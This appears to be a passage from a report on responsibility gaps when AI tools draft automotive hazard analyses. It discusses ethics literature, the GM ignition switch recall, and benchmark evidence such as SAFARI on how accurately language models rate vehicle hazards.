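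A hazard-drafting tool is easier to supervise than a lift because an engineer can read its output before it affects anyone. A closer case is the system Matthias discusses that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because the system is meant for places that have no expert. A carmaker does have experts, and in the trailer case the gap arose because the company gave its expert too little time. A different schedule could have closed it.

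Matthias adds that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result. This claim is too strong for hazard analysis, where a machine's draft may save time even counting the time for a proper review.

Matthias's account of operating manuals also suggests that a tool supplier owes its customers test results showing where the tool fails. A manual transfers responsibility to the operator because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do. A warning that "output may be incomplete" does not let an engineer predict what the tool will miss. If tests showed that it misses, say, a third of hazards involving trailers, the engineer would know where to look, and it would be fairer to expect the engineer to find the missing hazards. The supplier would have to run those tests because, as Matthias points out, nobody can simply inspect a neural network to see what information it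 lacks.

Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. This is closer to the view described here, which mainly concerns what organisations decide.

### Four gaps in one case

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of several problems, and that large organisations can cause these problems without any learning machine. They distinguish four gaps, which the trailer case can illustrate.

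| Gap | What is missing | In the trailer case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | The engineer lacked time, the manager had reason to trust the tool, and the supplier did not know the car could tow |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The engineer can explain the rows but not why towing is absent |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A regulator that relied on the company's documents cannot say how the analysis missed towing |
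| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineer assumed that the tool had searched for every hazard, or knew it had not but gave in to the deadline |

Active responsibility is the most useful of these to a company because it concerns what people do before anyone gets hurt. It can fail because people do not realise that something is their duty, or because they know it but lack the training or strength to act on it, for instance under pressure from superiors. A training course can teach engineers that they must search for missing hazards, but it will not help those who already know this and have only four hours to do it.

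Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think responsibility gaps matter partly because people who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to be careful. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

Some philosophers are less worried about gaps in responsibility. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. This is a good reply for hazard analysis because safety engineers, unlike bridge builders, lack long-established standards for this work. They have no agreed figure for how long the review of an AI-drafted HARA should take or how many missing hazards a reviewer should find, so it is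 hard to contradict a company that says it took reasonable care.

### The moral crumple zone

After a fatal crash, a person who had little control may still get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which deforms to absorb the force of an impact and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

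One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

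Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

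The engineer in the trailer case is exposed to blame in a similar way. The crash would be public and the signature easy to find. The tool would appear to have worked, since every row it produced was plausible, and managers could say that the engineer had failed to check it. However, the operators at Three Mile Island had to act quickly amid alarms, while a safety engineer can usually ask for more time or refuse to sign. Elish's evidence also comes from a few well-known accidents and the way Americans discussed them, so it does not establish how often companies blame their safety engineers.

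### Mapping responsibility by role

A company can reduce the risk of unfair blame by working out before release who is responsible for what. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this from the University of York. The method uses statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, action or omission. Each statement also gives the type of responsibility. For example, the tool that omitted the trailer hazard has causal responsibility for that omission.

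A team of specialists builds and checks the model in five steps:

1. List the people, organisations and AI systems involved in using the system, with their tasks, duties and documents.
2. Add the people and organisations who developed it.
3. Draw a diagram of who does each task, who uses the result and who reports to whom.
4. Ask of each task what would happen if it were missing, insufficient, late, incorrect, duplicated, given to the wrong person or given to someone with too much to do.
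5. Judge the effect on safety, and add or reassign tasks where necessary.

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The model also shows Uber's weak risk analysis, its limited monitoring of drivers and its decision to deactivate the car's automatic braking. Ryan Conmy and colleagues add that Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim, so no court ruled on its liability.

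The table below applies the method to the trailer case. The assessor here also reviews the HARA.

| Role | Responsible for | What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Judging the rows and searching for missing hazards | Overloaded: four hours for 400 rows | A list of the engineer's own, saved before opening the draft |
| Safety manager | Planning the hours and checking that the item definition covers every permitted use | Insufficient: no hours for a search, and no mention of towing | A comparison of the item definition with the sales specification |
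| Assessor | Checking that someone searched, and testing the result | Missing: assumed that the engineer had done so | Asking which uses the engineer had considered and ruled out |
| Tool supplier | Telling customers about known weaknesses and model changes | Late: reported poor results on towing after the release | A contract that requires notice before use |
| Executive | Approving the tool and the release date | Incorrect: counted the hours saved but not the hours needed for review | A written reason for the schedule, with the safety manager's advice attached |

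The table shows how one person's omission made another person's job harder. The safety manager let an incomplete item definition through, the tool worked from it, and the engineer then had to notice something missing from both documents.

Ryan and colleagues found a similar problem in their own AI system, which predicts complications of diabetes. Many of their proposed remedies gave the clinician extra tasks, such as studying the system's explanations and discussing the prediction with the patient. They concluded that the system might increase the clinician's burden, and that the clinician could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors that began elsewhere. A carmaker should be suspicious if the last column of its own table lists more careful checking by the engineer in every row.

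Evidence for the method is limited. Ryan and colleagues applied it to an accident whose causes they already knew and to a system they were building, and validated it mainly through expert and peer review. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) compares a related method, which turns responsibility gaps into written requirements for human oversight, with an established way of writing requirements. Experts rated the related method's results higher on average on six of seven measures of quality. However, most of the participants were students, and better requirements documents do not necessarily lead to safer decisions.

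### What professional autonomy requires

Mao and colleagues argue that accountability needs at least one person with both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Nobody in the trailer case had both. The executive could move the release date but knew little about the HARA, while the engineer understood the HARA but could not move the date. Engineers need four working conditions to have both control and understanding.

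Engineers need access to the reasons behind a suggestion. Besides the tool's own explanation, they should be able to see which version of the item definition the tool received, which sources it used, and what instructions the company or supplier added. None of this directly explains a missing hazard, because the tool's explanations cover only the rows it wrote. A list of the driving conditions it covered would help more, because an engineer could notice in a minute that towing was missing.

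Independent analysis needs protected time, with its own line in the safety plan. Otherwise, reviewing the 400 rows will use up whatever hours are available. Suppose the plan allows 16 hours for the engineer's own search and then 33 hours for the review. If the project falls behind, a manager can still cut the 16 hours, but only by signing a change to the plan, which makes a named person responsible for the cut.

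The right to work without the tool is harder to define. An employer can reasonably insist on a tool that finds hazards its engineers miss, and refusing to look at the results could be dangerous. The right should cover an engineer's first analysis and any task on which the tool has proved unreliable, but it should not allow the engineer to ignore what the tool finds later. The company has to set targets that assume some unaided work, or engineers who use the right will fall behind those who do not. Unaided work may also help engineers keep the skills they need for good reviews.

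An engineer who discovers the trailer hazard a week before launch needs the authority to stop the release and protection from retaliation. Ryan and colleagues cite research on Uber's test programme which found that staff were under pressure to deliver and that the company discouraged them from raising safety concerns. One workable rule is to hold the release until a named executive decides, and to require an executive who overrules the engineer to put written reasons in the safety case. A false alarm then delays the release only until the executive overrules it. Retaliation is harder to prevent, because it can take the form of a poor appraisal or a transfer months later, so someone outside the engineer's line of management should track what happens to people who have stopped a release.

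### How authority and information failed at General Motors

Companies had these problems long before they had AI tools. General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars with a faulty ignition switch. By 2014 it had acknowledged more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long, and he gave the main findings to a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

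The ignition key could turn too easily from the running position to "accessory". When it did, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalling, but those who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not understand its effect on the airbags. They treated the fault as a matter of customer satisfaction, and committees debated whether any fix was worth the cost. That debate might have been reasonable for a minor nuisance, but it left out the most dangerous effect. A HARA that omits a hazard can mislead the people who make later decisions in the same way.

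In 2006 the engineer who had approved the substandard switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. GM's investigators could not understand why the accident data for newer cars looked so different. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, a Wisconsin state trooper and researchers at Indiana University connected the switch to the airbags in 2007. GM's staff did not realise that the switch had changed until 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them. The recall came ten months later.

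It was also unclear who had the authority to act. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" and that nobody could identify the decision-maker. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes a reluctance to report problems to superiors or put safety concerns in writing.

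The fair amount of blame differs from person to person. It is fair to blame the engineer responsible for the switch, who had the authority to approve it, knew about the later change, and told GM's safety engineers that there had been none. The investigators lacked a fact that a colleague had concealed, although they could have taken two switches apart themselves.

GM dismissed 15 employees, but Valukas's report cleared its top executives of having known about the defect. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette argued that not knowing did not absolve them. Her argument is persuasive because executives decide how safety information reaches them, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse for them than for an investigator. Their ignorance is also in some doubt. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator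 Anton Valukas* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety alleged that the report, which GM had commissioned, omitted evidence that senior management regarded stalling as a safety defect.

The case also suggests that autonomy can be risky. The Week's *GM's culture of unaccountability* reports the journalist Max Nisen's argument that GM's biggest failure may have been letting engineers make dangerous changes without oversight. One engineer could approve a substandard part and later replace it without investigators finding out. An engineer's power to approve a change alone needs much closer checks than the power to stop a release, because a hold puts no new danger on the road and an executive can lift it if it is unjustified.

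An AI tool might have helped GM's investigators, because GM's databases held information they did not use. But the tool would also have found one part number for two different switches, and could have wrongly ruled out the switch as the cause.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves nobody to answer

GM's failure also supports the main objection to this view. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." If five people share responsibility for a HARA, each can point to the other four. A single signatory at least knows that they will have to explain any mistake, which gives them a strong reason to be careful.

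Defenders reply that people can share responsibility without making it vague, provided each has a named role. Giving one person responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so the engineer can be fully responsible for searching for missing hazards and the executive fully responsible for the schedule. At GM, many people shared the undefined task of fixing the problem. The role table gives each person a different task, so it is possible to check whether they did it.

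People also need to know their roles in advance. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes a condition for automated vehicles that also suits hazard analysis. It must be possible to identify at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that they may be held morally responsible for it. An executive who learns of this role only after an accident does not meet the condition.

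The trailer case is a useful test, because small changes in the facts should change who has to answer:

- The engineer asked in writing for two more days, the safety manager supported the request, and the executive refused. The executive answers for the missing search. The engineer still answers for any careless decisions on the rows.
- The engineer had 16 protected hours, knew about the tow bar and spent the time on another project. The engineer answers for the missing search, and the assessor for not asking about it.
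- The supplier's tests had shown that the tool often missed trailers, but the supplier told nobody. The supplier answers for its silence. This does not excuse the safety manager, who should have noticed that the item definition left out towing.
- Everyone did their work well, and the hazard was one that no earlier project or accident had revealed. Nobody deserves blame.

The reply works in the first three versions, where an investigator could name the people at fault and say what each should have done. In the last version a culpability gap remains, and it would be unfair to fill it by blaming the engineer. Such a gap is hard to believe for a car sold with a tow bar, but it could occur with a less familiar hazard. The company would still have to explain its analysis to the victim's family and correct it, and the law would decide who pays compensation.

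A more practical weakness is that executives can influence who writes the role table. They could give engineers precise duties and themselves a vague one, such as "support a good safety culture". Even Ryan and colleagues, who had only public information about Uber, assigned safety culture to the company rather than to any individual. An assessor can test each entry by asking which person would have to answer for it and what record would show whether they had done it. The vague duty fails this test and could be replaced with one that passes, such as "approve the review hours and give a written reason for any cut".

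## How accurate AI is at vehicle hazard analysis

The four views of responsibility depend partly on how many errors AI drafts contain. An engineer might catch five wrong ratings in a 400-row draft, but is unlikely to catch two hundred. Reviewing and signing the draft is reasonable if nearly every rating is right, but if half are wrong, the engineer would do better to rate the hazards from scratch. The kind of error also matters, because a reviewer can see a wrong rating in the draft but not a missing hazard. Published tests provide a good deal of evidence about how well AI rates risk, but much less about how many hazards it misses.

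### What each kind of error costs

If a hazard is left off the list, engineers won't rate it, set a safety goal for it or test for it. An engineer could add it in a few minutes, but every later check relies on the same incomplete list, so the company may not discover the omission until someone crashes.

A hazard rated too low stays on the list but gets too little safety work. If a draft rates an ASIL C event as ASIL B, the share of single-point hardware faults allowed to go uncaught rises from 3 to 10 percent. If the draft rates the event QM, it gets no safety goal under ISO 26262.

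Overrating a hazard mostly wastes money and time. A team that treats an ASIL B event as ASIL D has to consider almost twice as many highly recommended methods. Overrating can also make the car less safe, because engineers who work on an exaggerated hazard have less time for a real one. A team that overrates the hazard of unintended braking may also restrict emergency braking to low speeds, where it prevents fewer deaths.

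### The SAFARI benchmark

The most detailed test of AI on automotive HARA dates from September 2026. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 anonymised cases from the HARA records of several industrial projects. Certified functional safety engineers had produced those records in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

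In every case, the malfunction is that the car produces drive force nobody asked for. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, the road layout, the weather, the visibility, the other road users, whether there is a driver, and the speeds and positions of those involved. The AI model first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then rates severity, exposure and controllability, writes a safety goal, and estimates how long the fault can last before it causes a hazardous event. The fixed table determines the ASIL from the three ratings, so a wrong ASIL means at least one rating is wrong.

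Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases and prompted each model in two ways. In the first, they gave the model three solved cases from a separate set of 1,600. In the second, called chain-of-thought prompting, they gave it the same examples and also instructed it to write out its reasoning before answering.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which combines two questions about each rating. Suppose engineers rated ten events ASIL C, and a model gives that rating to eight events, four of them correctly. Its precision is 4/8, or 0.5, because half of its ASIL C answers are right. Its recall is 4/10, or 0.4, because it found four of the ten. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

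F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the ratings, so a rare ASIL C counts as much as a common QM. A perfect model would score 1. QM is the most common result in SAFARI, so a model could be right often without being able to identify hazards. If 70 percent of events were QM (an illustrative figure), a model that always answered QM would be right 70 percent of the time but useless for safety, and its macro-F1 over the four ratings from QM to C would be only 0.21.

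The models' macro-F1 scores for the ASIL were not much better than that:

| Model | Examples only | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.260 | 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.164 | 0.182 |
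| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, but it assigned the correct ASIL in only 41.5 percent of cases. At that rate, a 400-row draft would contain 234 wrong ASILs.

### Comparison with a few simple rules

Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of rules that uses no AI. For severity, the rules assign S3 to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist. Other cases are rated by the difference in speed, with S3 at 30 km/h or more. For exposure, the rules start at E4 for urban roads and highways and E3 for parking, then subtract one step for bad weather or poor visibility. For controllability, they assign C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance. All other cases get C0, the standard's class for events that people can generally control.

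| Rating | Macro-F1 of the rules | Best macro-F1 of any model | Model settings below the rules, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

The 18 settings are the nine models, each tested with two prompting methods. When the models wrote out their reasoning, all nine scored below the rules on both severity and controllability. An engineer could write such rules in an afternoon and would not trust them to rate a real car. The controllability rule never assigns C1 or C3, so it is wrong on every case that engineers put in either class, yet it scored higher than most of the model settings.

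Wu and colleagues identify controllability as the main weakness and suggest that experts focus their checks there. But the best exposure score, 0.318, is also poor, so a reviewer who checked only controllability would miss many other errors.

### Why written reasoning made the drafts more dangerous

Companies often ask AI models to explain their ratings, because an explanation gives the reviewer something to check. In SAFARI, however, asking for the explanation first made the nine models together more likely to wrongly rate ASIL A, B and C events as QM. The error rate rose from 14.9 percent with examples only to 41.0 percent with written reasoning. For ASIL C events, the most serious in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent.

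In a HARA with 200 events that should get an ASIL, this would be the difference between leaving about 30 of them out of the safety work and leaving out about 82.

Several models were more accurate with written reasoning, including Qwen3.5-122B, which reached 53.3 percent, the highest accuracy of any setting. Accuracy probably rose because these models answered QM, the most common label, more often. This also made them dismiss more real hazards, which a company might not notice if it compared only the percentage of correct answers.

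When given only examples, the models averaged about 30 percent accuracy but dismissed only 15 percent of the events that needed an ASIL. Much of the remaining error was therefore probably overrating, such as giving an ASIL to events that engineers had rated QM. Following such a draft would be expensive, but safer than following one that dismisses 41 percent of the events that need an ASIL.

Written reasoning did help with one numerical task, improving eight of the nine models' estimates of how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. It would be reasonable to use written reasoning for that estimate but not for the ratings. These results concern reasoning written before the answer, so they do not show that an explanation written afterwards would do the same harm.

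### How one rating turns ASIL B into ASIL D

One of the published errors shows how much the controllability rating can affect the ASIL. A car slowing down at an urban junction produces unintended drive force at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which add up to eight and give ASIL B. The model gave the same ratings for exposure and severity but rated controllability C3, which raised the sum to ten and the result to ASIL D.

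Wu and colleagues think the model concentrated on how bad the collision would be and overlooked the distance available for braking. A rough calculation supports them, though not conclusively. If the car starts at speed *v*, accelerates at *a* during the driver's reaction time *t*, and then brakes at *b*, it stops after this distance:

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

At 40 km/h, *v* is 11.1 metres per second. Suppose the driver takes one second to react, the fault accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during that time, and the brakes then slow it at 7 m/s². The car stops after about 24 metres, well short of the person crossing. If the reaction takes 1.5 seconds and the fault accelerates the car at 3 m/s², the car needs about 37 metres and does not stop in time.

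The car was already slowing, so the driver's foot may have been on the brake, which makes a quick reaction likely. C3, the least controllable class, therefore looks too pessimistic. But a second group of engineers could reasonably argue for C2 and ASIL C, especially if the drive force was strong.

### What SAFARI leaves uncertain

Since the correct rating is partly a matter of judgement, it would help to know how well engineers do on the same cases. SAFARI has no separate human baseline, in which new engineers would rate the cases from the same short descriptions the models received and be scored in the same way. The two reviewers agreed on about 90 percent of the answers, but they were reviewing existing ratings, which makes agreement easier. Engineers would probably do much better than 0.261, but the size of the gap is unknown.

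The reference answers may also contain facts that the models were not given. In one published example, a car on an urban road travels at 40 km/h, 33 metres behind another travelling at 20 km/h. The engineers' description of the hazardous event places the car on a downhill road. The model's description has the car running into the vehicle ahead on a straight road, and Wu and colleagues count this as leaving out important context. The printed scenario does not mention a slope, though it may be a shortened version of what the model received. If it is complete, the model had no basis for including the slope. Part of the error is still real, because the model omitted the 33-metre gap given in the scenario and added that the road was straight, which the scenario does not state.

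Another AI model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the written descriptions from 1 to 5 against the engineers' text, and Wu and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. In a check on 180 outputs, Qwen's grades closely followed those of certified engineers. For naming the people at risk, 16 of the 18 settings scored above 0.93, which is not surprising when the scenario lists the other road users. For describing the chain of events that leads to harm, the best score was only 0.20, or about 1.8 on the original scale.

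A score of 0.20 does not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models generally describe hazardous events well. Either the descriptions were poor or the engineers' versions contained details unavailable to the models, and the published examples suggest some of both.

The benchmark covers only one malfunction and contains no ASIL D events, so any D rating is an overrating. The models had only three examples and brief instructions. A carmaker would normally have its own guidance, for example on how to rate exposure in rain, and a model with access to it might do better.

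More importantly, SAFARI hardly measures omissions. Every case supplies the malfunction and the driving situation, so SAFARI can detect details missing from a model's description but not whether the model would have identified a situation, such as towing, on its own.

### Whether newer models do better

AI companies have released stronger models since Wu and colleagues ran their tests, but nobody seems to have published SAFARI scores for them as of early December 2026. Newer models will probably do better at tasks that depend on careful reading and physics, such as using the 33 metres to judge whether a driver can stop. Improvement is less certain where the answer depends on conventions missing from the prompt.

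Larger models did not always score higher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash outscored the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro with both prompting methods, and Qwen3.5-122B outscored Qwen3.5-397B.

If a newer model made half as many errors as GPT-5.5, a 400-row draft would still contain about 117 wrong ASILs, and a reviewer who caught nine in ten would miss about 12. Errors would have to fall much further before checking the ratings took little work. A large improvement is possible, given how quickly AI has advanced, but a company should measure it on its own cases before relying on it.

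### Tests of complete HARAs

In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could produce a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that is consistent as a whole, which a benchmark of separate cases cannot measure. Their prototype, developed in a project led from Volvo Cars, produced a complete HARA from an item definition in less than a day without human intervention.

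The researchers first asked the model for the hazards of two functions without describing either. It gave sensible hazards for automatic emergency braking, which has plenty of public documentation, but wrong ones for a newer function that steers around obstacles. Tests on well-known systems can therefore overstate how well a model would do on new functions, where carmakers most need a fresh analysis.

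For the main test, they used the steering function and gave the model a description. Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing that AI had written them. They made 71 comments, although some were outside the scope of the study. The comments included all the costly kinds of error:

- Omission: one expert asked whether the analysis covered sharp turns, where unintended steering could make the car unstable.
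- Possible underrating of severity: the draft gave one event S2, although the car could have been travelling at 130 km/h.
- Possible underrating of exposure: some situations were so detailed that they could artificially lower the exposure rating.
- Inconsistency: a truck was approaching from the left in one column and stationary in the next.

Two of the nine experts gave the lowest mark for identifying the relevant hazardous events. One expert who doubted the list was complete later said finding scenarios was "more like a craft" and that no systematic method existed. The experts did not review a human-written HARA under the same conditions, so it is unclear how many comments a human team would have received.

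Nouri and colleagues then improved the prompts, added Volvo's internal process descriptions and showed the tool to four engineers who were working on a new function. The engineers found the safety goals it produced adequate for a first version, though some were irrelevant and some did not fully cover the hazard. The researchers decided against having AI filter out the irrelevant goals, because it might also remove goals that mattered.

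The HARA work in Nouri's 2026 thesis comes from this paper and another from 2024, so it provides little evidence about current models. Seldon's *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, though its summary gives no figures. It compared AI-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers, and found AI promising as a support for documentation and traceability, but not as a replacement for expertise.

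Results from the process industry are worse. Chemical plants use HAZOP, a method in which a team applies guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of the process. When AI did the analysis without human help, only 19 to 37 percent of its scenarios were semantically valid, according to *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). The safeguards the AI proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow. If the same bias appeared in a car project, the AI might suggest a warning in the owner's manual where a change to the brake controller would work better.

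### Tests on STPA

Studies of STPA report higher scores, but many measure only whether the AI's suggestions are good, not whether it found every hazard. On such a measure, a tool that makes five good suggestions and misses fifty hazards would score 100 percent.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and a list of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action or a hazard could arise. People familiar with STPA then sorted the shuffled results.

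| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The 98 percent figure is too high. The hazard list included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues had defined a scenario as incorrect if it did not pertain to the system or its environment. Counting those 22 as incorrect lowers the figure to 27 out of 50, or 54 percent. Human approval is a doubtful measure of accuracy if experts can accept a satellite fault in an analysis of aircraft brakes.

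The result for unsafe control actions is more believable, since all 50 concerned the right system. It is also better than the result of an earlier study that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, in which about half of the outputs were correct. However, the braking system comes from the public *STPA Handbook*, so the model may have seen it during training. The researchers also did not count how many unsafe control actions the model missed.

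They also tested a more clerical task, deciding which hazards could lead to which losses. For 75 pairs from five systems, the model found every link in the handbook. It also proposed links that the handbook lacks. These made up half of its proposed links for a radiation therapy system. Some look like omissions from the handbook. For example, the handbook does not connect unnecessary radiation exposure of a bystander with physical injury to a non-patient.

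Some evidence about omissions comes from a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analysis of automatic emergency braking with one that human experts had published. After one brief request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some on the experts' list. When the experts guided it step by step, it found everything on their list and more. However, the published list may have been incomplete, and ChatGPT might have learned from it.

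Qi and colleagues compared STPA-specific prompts with general ones on a second system, which manages electricity demand. The STPA-specific prompts raised the share of correct suggestions by about 6 percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct suggestions per control action.

Other recent work supports using AI to suggest possibilities but gives little idea of how many the AI misses. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes language models as effective at working through the checklist of unsafe control actions, but bases this on one example. By contrast, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each carried out an STPA alone.

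Martins, da Silva and colleagues did measure omissions in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*. They trained a small model to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how an aviation system will operate. On average, 80 percent of what it extracted was correct, and it found 81 percent of what it should have found. The 81 percent measures something different from the 84 percent that an AI would need, in the main example of Umair Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), before an AI-first draft stops doing harm. Extracting a hazard from a document is easier than thinking of one that the document does not suggest. AI had also written 99 of the 134 documents in the dataset.

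Stronger models seem to cover more in a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* used AI models to analyse the researchers' own hazard-analysis tool and checked the results for 21 principles for such tools. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 18, and a weaker pair covered 12. The check looked only for certain wording, and the models' instructions already contained the principles, so it did not test whether the models could find unknown hazards.

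### Fault trees and links between software modules

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a loss of braking, and divides it into combinations of causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Confusing the two can greatly change the calculated probability. If two independent brake channels each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. The chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 500, which is about 2,000 times as high.

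*JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro follow an existing fault tree to diagnose a malfunction in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. In some failures the model did not move on to the next question or gave the wrong solution, and in a small number it misread the structure of the tree or its gates. Models can therefore make logical errors even when given the correct tree. The benchmark does not test how well models draw up a tree from scratch, which is what a safety engineer would want from a drafting tool.

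AI does much better when the answers are already in the documents. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* describes a tool that looks up how software modules in a vehicle depend on one another. On 15 complex modules, it found all 95 documented dependencies and reported no false ones. An AI model without the search function did worse. The test set was small and carefully prepared, and the tool could not have found undocumented dependencies, which are often the dangerous ones in a real project.

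### Tests on safety cases

A safety case is hard to score because it has to persuade an assessor for good reasons. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang compared an AI-written safety case with one they had written themselves for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. When GPT-4o was given detailed information about the system, a template and an example, its text had an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 to the human version, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.21 when it was given only a short request.

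The difference shows how much the result depends on what engineers supply, since the information included material that the researchers had prepared for their own version. It does not show that the AI's safety case was sound, because the human version had problems that a faithful copy would repeat. One requirement allows an average error of only 0.001 metres in the predicted position of an obstacle, a precision nobody can achieve for a pedestrian. The hazard analysis behind it used only the guideword "wrongly", so it did not systematically cover predictions that come too late or not at all. An AI model that added the hazard of a late prediction could have scored lower for being less similar to the human version.

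Other researchers have noticed the same weakness in how studies measure success. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) points out that existing studies generate parts of safety cases without systematically evaluating their quality. The slide deck *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) criticises four studies that quizzed AI models on, for example, the elements of a notation for safety arguments. The answers are in manuals that anyone can read online. A model that answers such questions correctly may still be unable to tell whether the evidence in a safety argument supports the claim.

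### Which tasks the evidence supports delegating

AI does best when the answer is already in the documents and worst when it has to judge risk. The table below applies to the models researchers have tested, and a company could revise it after testing a newer model.

| Task | Evidence | Delegate to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking hazards to losses and finding documented dependencies | No misses among 75 pairs and 95 dependencies, but some false or disputed links | Yes, with a check of the proposed links |
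| Naming the people at risk in a given situation | Close to the engineers' answers in most SAFARI settings | Yes, as a first draft |
| Suggesting unsafe control actions | 78 percent useful in one small test, with omissions not counted | Only as additions to the engineer's own list |
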